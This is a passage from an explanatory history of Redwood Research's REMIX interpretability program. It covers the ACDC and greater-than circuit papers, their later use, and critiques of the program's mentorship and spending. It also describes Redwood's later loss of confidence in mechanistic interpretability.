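| IOI, task's own measure | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Docstring, KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Docstring, task's own measure | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |

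With the KL divergence, ACDC comes first on all three tasks. With the task's own measure, which for greater-than is the probability difference, it comes last on greater-than and IOI. The results also depend on the replacement values. On two tiny models that researchers had built to run a known algorithm, ACDC did poorly with values from other inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros. In one case, the order in which it tried the edges also affected the result. Anyone using ACDC on a behavior that nobody has explained yet has no known circuit to check the settings against.

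ACDC also tends to miss parts that work against the behavior. The IOI circuit includes "negative" heads that lower the probability of the right name. A search that rewards good performance tends to remove these heads, and ACDC found none of them when it used the task's own measure. With the KL divergence, it found them only at very low thresholds, which keep many more edges.

Conmy and colleagues admitted that the circuits they used as an answer key were unreliable, because people had found them by hand and had probably included some unnecessary edges and missed important ones. The greater-than comparison is also limited because Hanna and colleagues found their circuit the way ACDC does, by patching backwards from the output with 01 prompts. The match is good evidence that the algorithm can replace the manual work, but much weaker evidence that the circuit is correct, since any blind spot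 in the procedure would affect both results.

An experiment on induction, which didn't use human answers, compared how closely circuits of a given size reproduced the model's predictions. ACDC did slightly better than the alternatives for circuits with more than about 20 edges. The researchers also ran the methods on "reset" networks, controls that lacked the trained model's ability. The versions of the other two methods that replaced values with zeros still found circuits there, which suggests that they are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

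### A finding in a forum comment

Participants' own write-ups are harder to trace than the papers. In spring 2024, the AI Alignment Forum's *Redwood Research* tag page listed the call for applications but no project report with REMIX in its title. The page depends on people tagging posts, so this is weak evidence about how much participants wrote.

One result appears in a comment under *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post about two definitions of induction heads that researchers often mix up. One definition is based on the usual two-head mechanism. The other is based on behavior. Researchers feed a model a sequence of random tokens, repeat the sequence, and score each head on whether it attends to the right place and copies. The commenter described REMIX work on whether this score finds all the heads that use distant context.

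The REMIX researchers replaced the distant part of a given head's input with text from another document and measured how much worse the model became at predicting tokens. Some heads in GPT-2 small depended heavily on distant context but scored low as induction heads. The comment reporting this result gives no numbers, though the commenter expected to publish the evidence soon. The commenter did not know what these heads do, and thought they might perform something like induction on natural text or something quite different. Still, the result is a useful reason not to assume that heads that use context are induction heads.

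### Later use of the two papers

The greater-than task became a standard test case. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used it in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* to try out cross-layer transcoders, which break a model's computation into more readable features. Goodfire chose the task because researchers already understood its circuit well and because that circuit relies on MLPs, the parts of the model that transcoders are meant to explain.

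*Certified Circuits* (2026) used greater-than as one of three language tasks, but counted only the year immediately after the start year as correct, such as 1800 after 1799, which makes the task closer to counting than to the original greater-than. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) found that DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2, keeps 87.7% of greater-than performance but loses the IOI circuit entirely. However, the heads the paper identifies as encoding the year are in layers 0 and 1, where Hanna and colleagues' circuit has no heads, so the result is more evidence about the behavior than about their circuit.

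ACDC became a baseline that later methods tried to outperform. Conmy co-wrote one such paper in 2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every replacement at once, whereas ACDC tests edges one at a time. By 2026, new methods were no longer always compared with ACDC. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) compared its method with two forms of attribution patching instead, and did not use the greater-than task either.

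Later research still refers to ACDC, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared it with the same two gradient methods, and *MechRL* (2026), which cites both papers, trained a single system to find circuits for twelve behaviors of GPT-2 small. *IBCircuit* (2026) tested a newer method against human-made circuits, as Conmy and colleagues had done with ACDC. The newer method did better than ACDC on IOI but worse on greater-than, perhaps because greater-than has many right answers, which gives the method a less definite target to learn from.

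The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) includes ACDC among its six stable algorithms. Its developers compared all six on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, partly because all six fitted comfortably in memory only at that scale.

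## What organizers, participants and critics said about the program

The greater-than paper and ACDC show what a few people achieved with REMIX's support. Judging the program as a whole means relying on personal accounts, most of which come from people who had a stake in Redwood, heard about REMIX secondhand, or spoke years later.

### Forecasts made beforehand

Buck Shlegeris set out his doubts in the announcement that Nadeau and colleagues published in October 2022. He knew Redwood's research first-hand, though he was also recruiting for it. His main concern was that Redwood had studied behaviors it expected to be easy to explain. He called this "streetlight interpretability", after the fallacy of searching only where it is easiest to look. He suspected that tasks like IOI were exceptions, and that language models mostly do well through "huge piles of correlations and heuristics".

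His evidence was preliminary work on how a model chooses between "is" and "was" as the next word. The choice seemed to rest on a huge number of small effects, and he guessed that this was more typical of language models than IOI. He did not know how to apply existing techniques to a behavior like that, or even how to define a successful explanation of it.

Shlegeris still thought streetlight work was worth doing. He had found each new example useful so far, but he could believe that the benefit would shrink after about ten more projects. REMIX could reach that point in a single run, since 30 to 50 people would start roughly 8 to 17 projects if they worked in groups of three or four. By his estimate, then, the research alone might not justify running the program again, and the case for it depended heavily on his other argument, the training and experience it would provide.

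One commenter on the announcement thought the problems and methods were solid enough to give participants a reasonable chance of meaningful progress within a month. The commenter thought the field was still far from being able to rule out deception by a model, but could imagine large teams one day studying the most advanced models closely enough to notice it in time.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Redwood, wrote in a comment on causal scrubbing that he wanted to see whether REMIX participants could use the method to find circuits as well as check them, and how often well-meaning people would get false positives. Another commenter replied that finding circuits this way was already fairly easy with the kind of backward search that produced the greater-than circuit and that ACDC automates.

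His question about false positives is still open. Answering it would require a record of explanations that participants believed but that later turned out to be wrong, and neither paper includes one.

### What participants reported

Participants left few accounts beyond the credits in the greater-than paper. One attendee wrote on LessWrong, just after finishing, that the month had taught them that "life can just be an order of magnitude better". This short note is about the experience, not the research. People who had a disappointing month were probably less likely to post.

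*Mech Interp Project Advising Call* is a recording of Nanda's conversation with Tessa Barton and Kushal Jain, a REMIX team studying memorization in GPT-2 small. He held similar calls with several REMIX teams because he thought detailed feedback from a more experienced researcher was one of the best ways to improve. He published this one as an experiment, unsure whether others would find it useful.

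The best evidence about what alumni did next comes from a commenter at ARC Evals, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In spring 2023 the commenter wrote that Redwood's community building had been ARC Evals' biggest source of hires, accounting for three employees and two people on work trials. That count includes people who came through REMIX, MLAB, or working at or applying to Redwood, so it does not show how many of the five came through REMIX. The commenter also acknowledged being socially very close to Redwood.

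In a discussion with Greenblatt, Shlegeris says he thinks many MLAB participants, maybe the majority, now work on AI safety, but he accepts that a lot of them would have done so anyway. The same caution applies to REMIX, which probably attracted people already considering this kind of work.

A man who had worked at Redwood and taken part in its programs complained that the spending culture seemed excessive, according to Omega, an anonymous account that criticized AI safety organizations. He said that unused servers had run up bills of more than $10,000 and that nobody had hurried to shut them down. He did not say whether this happened during REMIX.

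### The critique of spring 2023

At the end of March 2023, a group writing as Omega published a long critique of Redwood on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The critique dealt mainly with Redwood's funding, staffing, publications and workplace culture, and gave REMIX only a few sentences. The group objected that Redwood had temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people to apply its interpretability methods. They had gathered from conversations that many of the projects lacked adequate mentorship and had failed in ways Redwood could have predicted and avoided. They added that Redwood did not plan to continue this research beyond the next six months, and questioned whether the program had been justified even on optimistic assumptions.

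These claims are hard to check. The critics were anonymous, relied on private conversations, and did not name a failed project or say how many there were. They did show Redwood a draft and invite corrections before publishing. The main writer, who had no background in technical AI safety, later admitted in a post by Omega that they had not checked some contributions thoroughly enough, partly for lack of time.

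The staffing figures make the complaint about mentorship plausible. The critics counted 10 researchers at Redwood when they wrote and 15 at its peak, including people on work trials. With 30 to 50 participants, each researcher would have had between two and five to mentor, even if all of them had mentored full-time. Most of those researchers were also fairly junior. The critics wrote that Redwood's most experienced machine-learning researcher had joined after four years at OpenAI, experience they considered comparable to that of a new PhD.

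However, Redwood had planned for team leaders and staff direction, and Variengien supervised Hanna and Liu. Some teams also got outside advice through calls with Nanda. But occasional calls can't replace a supervisor who follows a project daily, and a team might have sought them because it wasn't getting enough help in-house. The quality of supervision seems to have varied between teams, but the evidence doesn't show how many had none.

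One reader of the critique found the complaint about senior staff hard to act on, since experienced researchers were among the scarcest resources in the field. That is a reasonable defense of Redwood's hiring, but it doesn't do much to defend REMIX, because an organization that can't find enough mentors can still admit fewer people.

The critics also thought that REMIX was too expensive for its stage. In a follow-up comment, Omega estimated that as much as 25–30% of Redwood's spending had gone to scaling up projects such as REMIX before Redwood had a research agenda it was confident in. The critics put the funding for Redwood's own operations at about $14 million, so the estimate would come to $3.5–4.2 million if Redwood had spent all of it. But the estimate covers every project the critics considered premature, and they did not explain how they arrived at it or what share went to REMIX.

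They conceded that scaling up had been easier to defend before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major funder of AI safety work. Until then, many people in the field believed there was more money than good projects to spend it on. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, two days before applications to REMIX closed, so Redwood had designed the program while that belief was still common.

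Nanda, who defended Redwood in the comments, couldn't see how a funder could have got more good interpretability research for the money. Omega suggested one-year grants of about $100,000 each to 20 early-career researchers, with light mentorship such as a monthly call, followed by more money for those who did well. The initial grants would have cost about $2 million, given researchers much longer than a month to make progress, and let the funder judge the results before expanding. But a monthly call is less supervision than REMIX had promised, which makes the proposal an odd remedy for poor mentorship.

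Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that he shared many of the concerns but had important disagreements with parts of the critique. He thought Redwood's research output was too low, and blamed this largely on its organizational structure and on management practices that weren't solid enough. According to Omega, he also described scaling as an error. He was commenting on Redwood as a whole, and it was the critics who cited REMIX as an example of growing too fast. His comments still make that part of the critique more credible, because a chief executive has little reason to exaggerate such a failing.

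### Redwood's later view of its interpretability work

The critics were right that Redwood was about to leave interpretability. In their 2025 podcast, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood researcher, describe how they lost confidence in it. Shlegeris recalls walking around the empty classroom where he had been giving talks, during REMIX's week-long break, and wondering whether mechanistic interpretability made sense. He grew more and more skeptical. Greenblatt, who was probably away that week, remembers that they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began.

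Greenblatt's account is hard to reconcile with the announcement, in which Redwood Research called mechanistic interpretability one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover. He and Shlegeris were speaking more than two years later, and people often remember their doubts as starting earlier than they did. But if Greenblatt is right, Redwood brought dozens of people to Berkeley to do research that its leaders were losing faith in, though Shlegeris had at least told applicants about his main reservation.

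They give two main reasons for the change, both from Redwood's own research rather than REMIX participants' findings. One was that explanations researchers had proposed over the years scored much lower than expected when Redwood tested them with causal scrubbing. Greenblatt says the published literature had led them to think the field understood more than it did, though he adds that they may have read it carelessly.

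The other reason was Greenblatt's study of "is" and "was", most of which Redwood never published. He worked on models with two to four layers and rewrote each model's prediction as a sum of terms. First-order terms capture how individual words affect the prediction, second-order terms capture how pairs of influences combine, and so on. He then read a lot of web text to see what each term responded to. He found many small rules, such as attending slightly more to capitalized words, along with corrections that partly cancelled other rules. He could list some of them, but he found no simple way to write them all down, and no obvious way to reproduce the model's behavior except by training another model.

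Shlegeris considers the choice between "is" and "was" a better test of interpretability than the tasks in most published work, because it matters a lot to a model's overall loss and nobody picked it for being easy. Greenblatt adds that researchers often find one mechanism behind a behavior and present it as the explanation, without asking how much of the behavior it accounts for. Hanna and colleagues did measure this for the greater-than task, so Greenblatt's objection applies less to their work. The streetlight objection still applies, because comparing two numbers is much tidier than most of what GPT-2 small does.

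Greenblatt's results come from very small models. He suspects larger ones are mostly no easier to understand, but says the findings may not fully transfer. Shlegeris offers a reason why the problem might be general. Biologists can explain a cell in terms of proteins because a protein's parts are attached, and so interact far more with each other than with anything else. He thinks the values inside a neural network don't form clumps like this, so any description simpler than the raw mathematics may lose a lot.

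They also asked what detailed explanations would be for. Most of the problems they listed that might require looking inside a model had an easier first approach that did not involve explaining the model in human terms. Greenblatt points to later experiments at Anthropic in which researchers audited models for hidden problems and needed only to notice that a particular feature was active, without a full account of the mechanism.

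Shlegeris and Greenblatt both now think that Redwood should not have worked on interpretability, though Greenblatt is less sure. Shlegeris would rather have spent the time thinking about how AI development was likely to go and what a safety plan should contain. If Redwood was going to study models' internals, he thinks it should have worked like biologists with the first microscope, looking at many things, asking simple questions and reporting the answers. REMIX left room for exploration but planned to put all serious results through a formal test. Greenblatt thinks they made many of their mistakes because they weren't yet very good researchers and, among other things, had a poor sense of when to give up on something. To the extent that he is right, Redwood's disappointment is weaker evidence against interpretability itself.

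Shlegeris had reached a similar verdict in an earlier written review of causal scrubbing. He called the method a solid intellectual contribution that mainly produced negative results, which he said had led Redwood to abandon interpretability within a few months and move to other research. He thought few people had adopted the method because it is annoying to implement and makes their explanations look bad. He thought the explanations were in fact bad, since he believed nobody had ever produced a very faithful one for a model beyond toy size.

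A commenter replied that scrubbing had worked reasonably well on toy and very small models. The commenter had written a version by hand to test an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, and the explanation had held up well. Shlegeris's claim was about larger models, so this doesn't contradict it. But it shows that the method can give a nearly complete explanation a good score, which means the low scores elsewhere were not just due to an impossible standard.

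Shlegeris wrote in the review that he wished Redwood had never researched interpretability. But he said in the podcast that he now believes interpretability research is worth doing for reasons other than the ones Redwood started with.
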